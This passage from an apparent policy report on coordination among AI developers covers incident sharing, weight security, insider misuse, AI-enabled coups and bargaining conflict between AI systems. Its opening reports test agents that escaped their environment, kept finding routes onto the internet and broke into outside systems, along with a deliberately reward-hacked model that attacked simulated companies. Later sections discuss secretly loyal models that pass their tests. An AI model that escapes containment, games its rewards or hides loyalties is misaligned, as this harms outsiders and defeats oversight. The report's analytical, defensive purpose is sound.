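The content of a warning matters too. By 8 July OpenAI had told the software company JFrog about a flaw that its agents had exploited and rebuilt the affected system, but the agents found another way onto the internet the same day. A report on why they kept trying would have been more useful than one on a single flaw. OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm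 that a task is solvable before they run it, and to check every time that the test environment is sealed.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led to other useful disclosures. It prompted a review by Anthropic, which published its findings nine days later. Irregular told the other affected customers at about the same time. Anthropic also used details of the Hugging Face attack to build simulations. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could be cheated. In the simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated companies. None of the public models Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree. A brief admission that agents had escaped would not have provided enough detail to build these simulations.

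All four developers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and their sharing agreement had been in force for more than a year. Yet Anthropic learned from OpenAI's public announcement that it should search, and the other customers heard from Irregular. The Forum's channel does not seem to have carried these first warnings, though it may have carried others. Google's seven-week delay in disclosing left the public with an incomplete picture of the problem, but it probably did not cause further break-ins, because Irregular had already disabled the faulty test.

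### A precedent from aviation

Airlines faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misread the instructions for an approach to Dulles Airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

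The crash shows how much harm a missing warning can do, but it is hard to say how many crashes the system has prevented. Flying became much safer in the following decades, but airlines also introduced better simulators, more reliable engines and alarms that warn pilots of approaching ground, so the overall accident rate can't isolate the system's effect. The best evidence for the system is the individual hazards that airlines and airports corrected after reports.

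AI developers have less legal protection. After OpenAI's disclosure, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents about the attack (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). The request is reasonable when a company's models have broken into someone else's systems, but it could discourage other developers from reporting near misses. The Forum warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to reporting duties or penalties. A rule like the one in aviation could protect reports of near misses without excusing break-ins that harmed outsiders.

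### When sharing increases the danger

If every developer relies on the same safety method, one flaw in it can make all of them fail. Irregular's customers had this problem because they all inherited a single contractor's mistake. If five developers use different tests, each with an independent 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw, the chance that at least one test misses it is 41 percent, but the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same test, both chances are 10 percent. The shared test is safer if a single failure would be catastrophic, but more dangerous if society could recover from one failure and not from five at once.

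Developers can avoid this choice by running the shared test in addition to their own. With the same error rates, the chance that at least one developer misses the flaw falls to about 4 percent, and the chance that all do falls to one in a million. Real tests have overlapping weaknesses, so the improvement would be smaller. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* describes another danger, which is that a shared test can create a false sense of security. A system that passes the whole industry's test looks safer than one that has passed only its developer's.

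The other danger is that shared findings speed up capability more than safety. If safety research advances half as fast as capability research, a finding that speeds up the first by 20 percent and the second by 30 percent leaves safety further behind. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* therefore suggests sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing AI risks, perhaps with the help of national AI safety institutes. The Forum's limits on use have a similar purpose but are hard to enforce, because an engineer who has learned a better way to train models will still know it when working on the next product. Anthropic's advice on sealing a test environment carries less of this risk, since it helps a rival contain its models without making them more capable.

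## Keeping advanced AI out of malevolent hands

Sharing safety research helps developers build AI systems that do what their operators want, but it doesn't protect against operators who want to do harm. Malevolent outsiders could steal an advanced system, an employee could misuse it, or the developer's leaders or the officials who command it could use it to seize power. Coordination among developers is most useful against theft. It can also help prevent a seizure of power, but it can make one easier, because an agreement that binds developers closely together concentrates power.

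### People who would do harm on purpose

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) uses "malevolent" for people who score very high on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Its main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Althaus and Baumann suspect that such people are overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, because the traits often come with an obsession with power and may help them get it.

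A malevolent person in charge of an AI project would also worsen the dangers of misalignment and conflict between AI systems. Malevolent people take more risks, so such a leader would be more likely to ignore signs that a system is misaligned. They are also more willing to make threats and probably less interested in peaceful bargaining, and AI systems might pick up the same habits from them. In Althaus and Baumann's worst case, obedient AI enforces a dictator's rule forever.

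The evidence connecting malevolent leaders to these wider dangers is fairly weak. Leaders such as Stalin were never formally tested for malevolent traits, and historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders whose rule ended in catastrophe. Political instability and extremist ideologies may also explain more of the harm than any leader's character. A developer doesn't have to settle this question to protect its systems, since most of the safeguards below work the same way whatever the intruder's personality.

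### Theft and the weakest developer

A thief's main target is the model weights. The research organization RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and can use the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

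Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and thieves have a 10 percent chance per year of stealing each one. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. The table shows how much different improvements would help:

| | At least one theft in a year | At least one in three years |
|---|---|---|
| All five have a 10% risk | 41% | 79% |
| One becomes perfectly secure, four stay at 10% | 34% | 72% |
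| All five halve their risk to 5% | 23% | 54% |

A developer that makes itself perfectly secure protects its own investment but makes the public only slightly safer. Halving the risk of theft at every developer reduces the yearly chance of at least one theft almost three times as much. That is still far from enough, because a theft within three years would be more likely than not. To bring the yearly chance down to 10 percent, each developer would have to reduce its own risk to about 2 percent.

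The problem is worse if the thief can choose a target. Suppose an intelligence agency makes one serious attempt a year at whichever of five developers is easiest to rob, and has a 30 percent chance of success at any of them. If four developers cut that chance to 5 percent, the agency tries the fifth and still succeeds 30 percent of the time. If all five instead met a common minimum that held the chance to 10 percent, they would cut the risk of theft by two-thirds, even though four of them would have weaker security than in the first case.

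Both calculations assume that any of the five models would satisfy the thief. When one developer is far ahead, a state that wants the best model has to steal it from the leader, so the leader's security matters most. With Anthropic and OpenAI tied for the lead, a thief has at least two good targets, and for many crimes the second or third best model would be enough.

Thefts may also be less independent than in the table, because a flaw in a shared supplier's product could expose all five developers at once. The weakest-link problem also exists inside each company. RAND points out that good security on the main system achieves little if a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

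### Five levels of security

To compare protections, RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attackers each should withstand. Each level from SL3 up includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic protections |
| SL2 | More capable outsiders, but not insiders | Weights kept on a few monitored systems, first simulated attacks |
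| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for all work with the weights, a program against insider threats |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

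The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk, personally estimates that most frontier developers are finishing security level 2 (SL2) and moving to SL3, and that a few may have begun on SL4. Developers do not publish their levels. If the estimate is roughly right, most developers can stop skilled outsiders but are still working on protection against criminal gangs and their own employees, and could not stop a determined state. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

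The higher levels slow research because they restrict researchers' everyday work. RAND notes that SL4 requires much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels. For example, a data center might limit outgoing data to one megabyte per second. A thief would then need 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit still allows about 250,000 tokens of text per second, but developers who train one model across several data centers have to move much more data between them.

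*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, proposes such a limit. Each protected store of weights would be in a single facility, and staff would carry larger transfers between facilities on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that this could make training across several sites infeasible. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate work and do little to stop thieves.

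If strong security slows a developer's research by 10 percent, the developer is more than a month behind after a year. If all the leading developers adopt the same level of security, none falls behind the others as a result, so a common rule also reduces this part of the safety tax.

The draft is designed to postpone most of the burden. Its publisher, the SL5 Task Force, is a nonprofit whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They would start early on the things that take years, such as secure buildings and suitable chips, and leave the daily restrictions for later.

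This plan makes security less burdensome but does not specify when developers should switch. A developer that switches first still slows down before its rivals, so each has a reason to wait. Developers could solve this by agreeing on a trigger, such as the first model that can do most of a developer's research on its own. The trigger would have to come at least six months before the danger, because a thief could take the weights during the changeover. Starting early would also help protect against a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out, since those defenses largely overlap with defenses against foreign spies, according to Thiergart and colleagues.

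### Joint defenses against theft and copying

Developers already cooperate on some of this work. Members of the Frontier Model Forum warn each other about attempts to gain access to their models. A warning is most useful when it includes the method used and arrives before the thief tries another company. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the SL5 draft, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

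For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which security improvements matter most. Better sharing of information about threats and incidents ranked second, after a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Partnerships in which government and developers jointly pay for security ranked sixth. The argument for these partnerships is that developers face hostile states but cannot justify to their shareholders the full cost of resisting them.

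Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the contractor behind the faulty security tests of 2026. Irregular acknowledges that it could profit from several of the recommendations, including the partnerships, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias from this conflict of interest. The high ranking of information sharing is less suspect, because Irregular does not list information sharing among the recommendations that match its business.

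Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, lets a rival copy some of that model's abilities without access to its weights. RAND's security level 3 (SL3) therefore includes a limit on how many answers one account can get, and SL4 adds a step that rewrites outputs. A rival can get around the limit by opening many accounts or spreading its questions over several developers. If each of five developers sees only a fifth of the activity, none may find it suspicious, but by sharing information they could recognize that one customer is asking all of them the same types of questions.

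A joint ban on a customer could count as a boycott under antitrust law, so each developer should receive the warning and then decide for itself what to do about the account.

### Misuse by employees

Employees who already have access to a powerful model can misuse it without breaking in. Suppose one in 200 people would misuse the model if given access. If 100 employees have unrestricted access, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one of them would misuse it. Reducing the number to 20 lowers the chance to about 10 percent. If the developer also requires two people to approve every sensitive action, misuse would take at least two such people among the 20, and the chance falls below half a percent.

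Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unrealistic. Restricted software helps because most work with a model, such as running an experiment on the weights, does not require the ability to copy them.

The SL5 draft adds five levels of staff vetting. Employees at the lowest level get basic checks, and at the top two levels employees and their references are also interviewed. Anyone who enters a protected area unescorted needs the highest clearance and a second cleared person present. Thiergart and colleagues believe this is as close as a private company can get to a government security clearance, but leave open whether it is enough against foreign intelligence services.

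Althaus and Baumann would go further and screen people in powerful positions for malevolent traits, including those whose feedback trains AI systems. No reliable test exists yet. Clever people can lie on questionnaires, and the most dangerous have the self-control to appear kind for years. Interviews with former colleagues are harder to fake but can also mislead, and a company or government could use a test to discredit its critics.

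Because malevolent people are rare, even a good test would flag more harmless people than dangerous ones. If 10 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, a test that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would flag 8 dangerous people and about 50 harmless ones, and would miss 2 dangerous people. A developer could reasonably treat a flag as a reason for closer checks, but should not treat it as proof.

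A developer might also be reluctant to screen its own leaders. Althaus and Baumann observe that ruthless people can be good at negotiating and motivating staff, so a company may profit from the traits that endanger everyone else. A shared standard for senior appointments would remove the disadvantage of being the only company to turn such people away. Althaus and Baumann believe screening would be valuable even if only a few organizations adopted it. That is true, but a malevolent candidate whom one developer rejects can apply to another, just as a thief can target a developer with weaker security.

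### How leaders could seize power with AI

A two-person rule fails if the person who wants to break it also appoints the second person. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways the head of an AI developer or of a government could use very advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy.

The simplest way to use AI for a coup is to replace people with AI systems that obey only the leader. Coups have always needed many helpers, and helpers can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces did not carry out a planned assault on the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems operate the weapons and run the ministries, a leader who controls them no longer needs the consent of soldiers and officials. Davidson and colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against such uses, so that a system would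 refuse to help with a coup no matter who gave the order.

Secret loyalty is harder to notice. The head of an AI developer could train a system to serve them secretly while it appears to serve its customers. The system would pass its tests, armies and agencies would install it, and it would act only at the right moment. If it helped build its successors, it could also pass the loyalty on to them. Davidson and colleagues therefore call for audits that look for hidden loyalties. Some methods that Apollo Research uses at OpenAI to look for covert misbehavior might help, although a model secretly loyal to the developer's own chief executive would be a different problem.

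A few people could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons, planning and persuading. They could use this advantage to gain more and more power before openly breaking the law. The remedy is to give several independent groups, such as different parts of government and outside evaluators, access to the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical tasks from more than one developer.

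This all concerns systems more capable than those that armies and governments use today, so no past case can confirm or refute it. For some time, a would-be dictator would still need people to maintain power plants, guard buildings and repair machines. But the precautions are much easier to introduce before anyone has a strong interest in blocking them, and most cost little compared with SL5 security.

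Current agreements hardly address this route. The published outline of the White House Accord, for example, contains no rule about who may instruct an internal model. Developers could add one without slowing their research much. They could keep complete records of how executives use the most capable internal systems, require two people from different parts of the company to approve unusual uses, and let an embedded evaluator read the records. Rivals would benefit from a shared rule because each would have some assurance that another company's leaders were not using an unreleased model against it.

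### One strong project or several rivals

Coordination can make a seizure of power easier. If the leading developers merged, or agreed to let one committee control all their advanced systems, they could protect the weights in one place instead of five and would have no domestic rival to race against. But whoever captured the merged company or the committee would control all of those systems, and no other developer would have comparable ones to resist with.

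Separate developers can check one another. If one company's leaders began to misuse their most capable model, other developers might detect the abuse, help the victims and supply the government with systems that those leaders did not control. Employees who objected could also find work elsewhere. The separation of powers, which Althaus and Baumann mention as an existing safeguard against malevolent rulers, works on the same principle.

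The two arguments can be compared numerically. Suppose each of five developers faces a 10 percent chance per year that a malevolent person captures it by any route. When that happens, the remaining developers contain the damage with probability *c*. The yearly chance of an uncontained capture is then

1 − (1 − 0.1(1 − *c*))^5.

If nobody could contain the capture of a merged project, keeping five developers is safer only when *c* is above the value in the right-hand column:

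| Yearly chance that someone captures the merged project | Containment needed for five developers to be safer |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 56% |

A merger looks better if it can maintain much stronger security than its members had, and worse if it attracts more powerful enemies or gives more people access to the controls. The numbers are invented, but they show that neither merging nor staying separate is always better. Having rivals helps only if they can usually stop the harm.

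That depends on the type of harm. A terrorist who uses a stolen model to spread a deadly virus may cause a disaster before any rival can react, so *c* is low and it is safer to have fewer places to steal from. This is the best argument for concentrating advanced AI in a few developers. The best argument against it is the risk that insiders attempt a coup. Taking over a country takes longer and requires control of many institutions, so rivals with equally good systems have a better chance of stopping it.

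Rivals also have to be nearly equal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that whichever state first builds AI far more capable than humans could dominate all others. Other analysts believe that spies would soon end any such lead by stealing the model. If they are right, theft has the benefit of restoring the balance between states, though the country that receives the stolen model may have a worse government than the one that lost it. Excellent security would keep the model from criminals, but it would also make a lead last longer, giving the model's legitimate owners more time with exclusive power.

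A balance of power between states is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments may each believe they are stronger, or fear that the other is about to pull ahead and strike first. A race to preserve the balance also leaves less time for alignment, so competition can protect against one malevolent leader while making it more likely that nobody controls the systems.

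Most forms of coordination avoid this choice because they leave each developer in command of its own systems. A common pace, shared warnings and a common level of security may even preserve the balance by preventing one company from getting too far ahead. The danger rises when an agreement creates a single set of controls, as would happen if rivals built a joint system to avoid conflict between their AI systems. Partners in such a project would need safeguards that separate companies have by default, such as several bodies that must consent to major actions and independent copies of the records.

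Government control of AI also needs safeguards. Amodei's proposed law would let authorities stop a developer from training a model or using it internally. This power is less dangerous than command over a system because officials couldn't order the system to do anything. But an official who stopped every developer except a favored one would create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. A court or an independent board could reduce that danger by reviewing each order to check that the same rule applied to every developer.

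### What released weights change

These protections apply only to models whose weights remain secret. RAND notes that once a developer publishes the weights, securing particular copies no longer has any value. Users can then also remove the model's safeguards. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most known frontier models from China are completely open in this way.

Security at the leading developers therefore delays misuse more than it prevents it. If open models reach a certain ability six months after the best secret ones, perfect protection against theft keeps that ability from criminals for six months. That delay can still help a great deal. The flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox are much less useful to an attacker if the browser's makers have repaired them before an open model can find them. The delay would help less against an engineered virus, since a vaccine or better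 ventilation may take years to reach everyone.

The decision to publish a model's weights is also subject to the unilateralist's curse, because one developer that wrongly judges a dangerous model safe can undo the caution of all the others. Developers could agree to test every model for a few specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and not to publish the weights of any model that fails. To be effective, the agreement would have to include Chinese developers, who would be giving up one of their main ways of attracting users.

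One advantage of open weights is that they make exclusive access harder to maintain. A government or company that abuses its own model cannot take open models away from everyone else, and outside researchers can search open models for hidden loyalties. How well this protects people depends on how close the open models are to the best secret ones, and on who has the chips. A leading developer with 100,000 chips can run far more copies of the same model than a university with 100. Open models that trail the best ones by a year may therefore give criminals enough help to do serious damage without giving citizens enough to resist a government that has the newest systems and most of the computing power.

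## Why AI systems from different developers may end in conflict

Protecting AI systems from thieves and would-be dictators does not stop the systems from fighting one another. Torges's warning that even faithful systems could end up in a costly conflict rests on four premises:

- Several powerful AI systems have to divide something that more than one of them wants, such as territory or the resources of space.
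- Both sides would prefer many possible agreements to a fight, but each side has a different favorite.
- Neither alignment nor intelligence picks out one of these agreements. Alignment gives a system its developer's goals, and intelligence helps it pursue them, but neither determines what both sides should accept as fair.
- Developers who train their systems separately may end up with systems that accept different agreements or take different threats seriously.

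Alignment would prevent conflict between two AI systems only if they had identical goals and knew it, which is unlikely for the systems of rival companies or states. Torges also doubts that greater intelligence would be enough. He argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of settling the Cuban Missile Crisis.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes conflict between AI systems from miscoordination, in which systems with the same goal get in each other's way, and from collusion, in which they work together against people's interests, for example by keeping prices high. The report also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely, including chain reactions in large networks and competitive pressures that favor aggressive systems. Two others, missing information about the other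 side and the inability to make binding promises, are also the main causes of war according to a well-known theory in political science.

### Why rational parties fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states that know war is costly do not settle beforehand. In his example, two parties can agree on a division of $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for a 50 percent chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any division that gives each more than $30.

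More generally, suppose A would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cost A and B the shares *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ of the prize. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer a settlement to a fight when A's share is between

*p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ.

This range is *c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ wide, so more destructive weapons leave more room for a deal.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational parties may still fail to settle within the range. One is that each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. If both parties in the example are certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division satisfies both. They could correct the error by comparing what they know, but each gains by appearing stronger than it is. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan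 had much better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced what it knew.

A party may even risk a fight knowingly. Suppose A doesn't know whether fighting would cost B $10 or $40, while the other numbers stay the same. B then accepts no less than $40 if its cost is low, but as little as $10 if its cost is high. A can safely ask for $60. But if A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B's cost is high, asking for $90 is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = $66 on average, so A does better by accepting a 40 percent chance of a fight. B can't prevent this by saying its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high.

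The other reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides now prefer an agreement that one of them would later break. A country about to become much stronger may promise restraint, but its neighbor has little reason to trust it and may attack while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes this as a serious danger when one state is close to building superintelligent AI. Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but notes that the parties could usually pay compensation or take turns. Powell (2006) regards these disputes as commitment problems too.

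Both of Fearon's reasons could apply to AI systems. Torges adds two more: different rules for what counts as a fair deal, and different beliefs about whether a threat is real.

### Different rules for a fair deal

In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend a concert together but disagree about which one. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a version with these payoffs:

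| | B goes to Bach | B goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going to either concert together is stable, and both players prefer it to going alone. A utilitarian rule, which maximizes the total payoff, favors Bach (5 instead of 4). An egalitarian rule, which maximizes the worse-off player's payoff, favors Stravinsky (2 instead of 1). The mathematician John Nash proposed maximizing the product of the two payoffs, which favors tossing a coin to choose the concert. The players then get 3 and 1.5 on average, and the product is 4.5 instead of 4 for either concert. If A follows the utilitarian rule and B the egalitarian one, they go to different concerts and get nothing.

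The difficulty comes from the asymmetric payoffs. If one concert gave the players 3 and 2 and the other gave them 2 and 3, a coin toss would satisfy all three rules. When the payoffs are asymmetric, rescaling one player's payoffs can change the utilitarian and egalitarian choices. Nash's rule avoids this, but it can leave a player worse off when the available payoffs improve.

Two AI systems can end up in conflict because they follow different rules for dividing resources, even if both rules are reasonable. For example, systems A and B have to divide 100 units of energy from a power station that their developers built together. A's developer paid 60 percent of the cost, and A divides in proportion to payment, so it refuses less than 60 units. B divides equally, so it refuses less than 50. Together they demand 110 units, so at least one of them will refuse any division. A refusal leads to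 a conflict in which each side loses the equivalent of 40 units.

Both rules are defensible. Dividing by payment rewards those who invest, and A would accept 40 if its developer had paid only 40 percent. Dividing equally is simple and avoids arguments about who contributed what. Each rule also works well when both systems follow it:

| | B divides equally | B divides by payment |
|---|---|---|
| A divides equally | 50, 50 | At least 50 for A and 40 for B |
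| A divides by payment | −40, −40 | 60, 40 |

In the lower left cell, the systems demand 110 units in total and end up in conflict. A would have been 90 units better off accepting 50, and B 80 units better off accepting 40. In the upper right cell, the systems also follow different rules, but they demand only 90 units in total and can share the rest. Different rules therefore cause a conflict only if the systems' combined demands exceed what is available.

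It may seem irrational for B to refuse 40 units when refusing costs it 40. But if others know that B accepts any offer better than a fight, they can offer it nothing. Suppose B's developer can build a firm system that insists on 50, or a flexible one that everybody knows will accept 40. The flexible system always gets 40. If a fraction *q* of its counterparts insist on 60, the firm system gets on average

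50(1 − *q*) − 40*q* = 50 − 90*q*,

which is more than 40 if *q* is below about 11 percent. For A's developer, choosing between a firm demand for 60 and a known willingness to accept 50, the limit is 10 percent. If both developers expect to meet few stubborn systems, both build one.

Developers may also produce such systems unintentionally. Torges suggests that a system could become stubborn because training rewarded stubbornness, or because it learned from examples of people rejecting unfair offers.

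### Different beliefs about a threat

Two systems that agree on what is fair may still misjudge what the other will do. Suppose A threatens to do 40 units of damage unless B gives up 20. B does better by giving in only if A is more than 50 percent likely to carry out the threat. A expects B to give in because it learned to bargain among systems that usually carried out their threats. But B learned among systems that usually bluffed, so it puts the chance at 30 percent and refuses, expecting to lose only 12 units. If A then carries out the threat, B loses 40. A can repeat the threat before acting, but B learns nothing from this if a bluffer would repeat it too.

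Torges calls this the prior selection problem. A prior is what a system believes before it has evidence about the case at hand. A system's priors could depend on the random numbers its training started from, or on the opponents it happened to meet.

Fearon's theory rules out such a disagreement between fully rational parties. Like the economist John Harsanyi, he holds that rational agents with the same information reach the same beliefs. Any remaining difference must then come from limited reasoning, which suggests that more capable systems should disagree less. Torges replies that the evidence about another agent often fits several models of how it will behave. This is convincing for rare crises, since a system that has kept a thousand small promises may never have faced a choice like the one in a nuclear standoff. It is less convincing for everyday dealings, where both systems can learn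 from many similar cases.

### Why the systems may be unable to settle it later

Capable systems may still end up in conflict if they discuss principles before making demands. In the power station example, the choice between the two principles decides who gets 10 of the units, so A and B would disagree about the principle just as they do about the energy. They could split the difference and give A 55 units, but this rewards exaggeration, since A would have received 60 if it had demanded 70. Splitting the difference is also a third rule that they would have to agree on, a regress Torges describes as "incompatibility problems all the way down".

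One system could end the dispute by adopting the other's rule, but Stastny and colleagues point out that a system willing to follow either rule will end up following the one preferred by a less flexible opponent. Developers who foresee this may try to commit their systems to a favorable rule before their rivals do. By the time the systems meet, training may have made their rules hard to change.

The systems would not necessarily fail. People face the same regress whenever they argue about how to settle an argument, and they often end it by following a precedent or asking a third party. Torges grants that many advanced systems may be reasonable enough to look for principles that both sides can accept. But he argues that developers have no guarantee that training will produce this kind of reasoning, and that a single failure between heavily armed systems could be catastrophic.

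### How separate training could create a mismatch

An AI system that fails to reach agreements during training usually earns less reward, so it learns to cooperate with its training partners. If another developer trains its system with different partners, the two systems may learn incompatible ways of reaching agreements.

Torges compares this with people who grow up in different cultures. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. He cites a 2005 study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, in which average offers ranged from 25 to 57 percent across fifteen small-scale societies. Among Western university students, they usually ranged from 42 to 48 percent. A person used to offers of 50 percent might well reject an offer of 25 percent.

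Most studies of games between people from different cultures also find that they cooperate less than people from the same culture do. Torges considers this weak evidence for his argument, because people may simply distrust strangers.

Stastny and colleagues tested this idea with simple learning agents. They compared how well agents did with partners they had trained with (self-play) and with partners that had trained separately (cross-play). Two of the four games had only one obvious way to cooperate, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation usually survived cross-play there. The other two were a repeated version of the concert game above and a game of collecting coins on a grid. In these games, agents with the same idea of fairness did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play, and agents with different ideas of fairness usually did much worse.

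In the coin game, a disagreement about fairness can turn into punishment. Two agents can collect some coins only by working together, and these coins benefit one agent more than the other. Each agent can also collect others alone. A utilitarian agent expects both to go only for the shared coins, but an agent that dislikes inequality expects the disadvantaged one to sometimes take a coin for itself. The utilitarian agent treats this as cheating and retaliates.

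Stastny and colleagues scored the results so that 1 is the best outcome under one of the fairness rules and 0 is a complete breakdown. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents 0.95. A mixed pair scored only 0.12 in one arrangement, but 0.92 when the agents switched roles. As in the power station example, the second arrangement was probably harmless because neither agent demanded more than the other would concede.

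The researchers deliberately gave these agents conflicting rules, so the low score shows how much damage a mismatch can do but not how often one would arise. Better evidence on that comes from agents in the experiment that used the same learning method and had no explicit fairness rule. They sometimes settled on different concerts in separate training runs and then failed to coordinate when they met. But all the agents in the study were very simple and could not talk to one another, whereas language models can explain their goals and have learned from much of the same human writing.

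### Language models that share and bargain

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of language models share a limited supply of resources. Each model had private projects that needed different resources. The two could exchange up to five messages each before both placed their orders, and if they ordered more of anything than there was, both got nothing for that round. Each game lasted four rounds. The table gives the results for the games with the strongest conflict of interest, in which the best joint result was about half of what the two models could have earned if neither had to share:

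| Pair | Rounds lost to excessive orders | Share of the best joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 22.7% | 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 30.0% | 63.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 38.8% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 63.8% |

These results count against the idea that systems from different developers are especially likely to clash. In these games, every mixed pair lost fewer rounds than either model did when paired with a copy of itself. Yao and colleagues suggest that different habits may help when goals conflict. When the goals were compatible, the advantage shrank, and a weaker model often held back a stronger partner.

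Pairs of models in the experiment also often missed the best division, even though each model could find it alone when it had all the information. They stuck to early proposals, settled for equal shares when another division would have earned more, or lost track of what they had agreed. These are mostly failures of communication, which better models might avoid, but disagreements about fairness might persist even if both sides understood each other perfectly.

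*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides more direct evidence about bargaining. It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. But when models from different developers bargained, they all demanded average shares of between 32 and 51 percent. Two models at the top of this range would demand 102 percent in total and couldn't settle, but most pairs would demand less than 100 percent and could.

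This is fairly reassuring, though only 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, played against one another, and averages can hide occasional extreme demands. The trial counts Affonso gives for the study's two parts also add up to more than the stated total. More importantly, half is an obvious share to ask for when both players are in the same position, but there is no such obvious split between developers that contributed different amounts or need a resource to different degrees.

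Models also differ in which offers they accept. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, made a range of offers to models that would receive 40 points if they refused. A model maximizing its points should reject any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models set its limit at 40. Two moved their limits part of the way towards 40, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three had no clear limit.

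*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) tested models that were assigned different attitudes to fairness. GPT-5.4 nano accepted as few as 30 percent of the offers in some combinations, while three larger models accepted at least 80 percent in nearly all of them. By contrast, the GPT model in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) accepted an offer of $1 in all 100 trials. A system that accepts such low offers would rarely start a conflict, but its developer would have a strong reason to make the next version less willing to accept them.

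### Whether similar training makes systems alike

If all developers train their systems on similar text with similar methods, the systems may share enough ideas of fairness to get along. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this. In one game, an OpenAI model and a partner had to divide disks on a board without communicating, and both lost money on every disk they disagreed about. When matched with the recorded choices of human players, the model did about as well as a cooperative player. It may have learned enough about human conventions to guess which disks people would consider theirs. Two models that learned these conventions might be able to guess each other's choices too.

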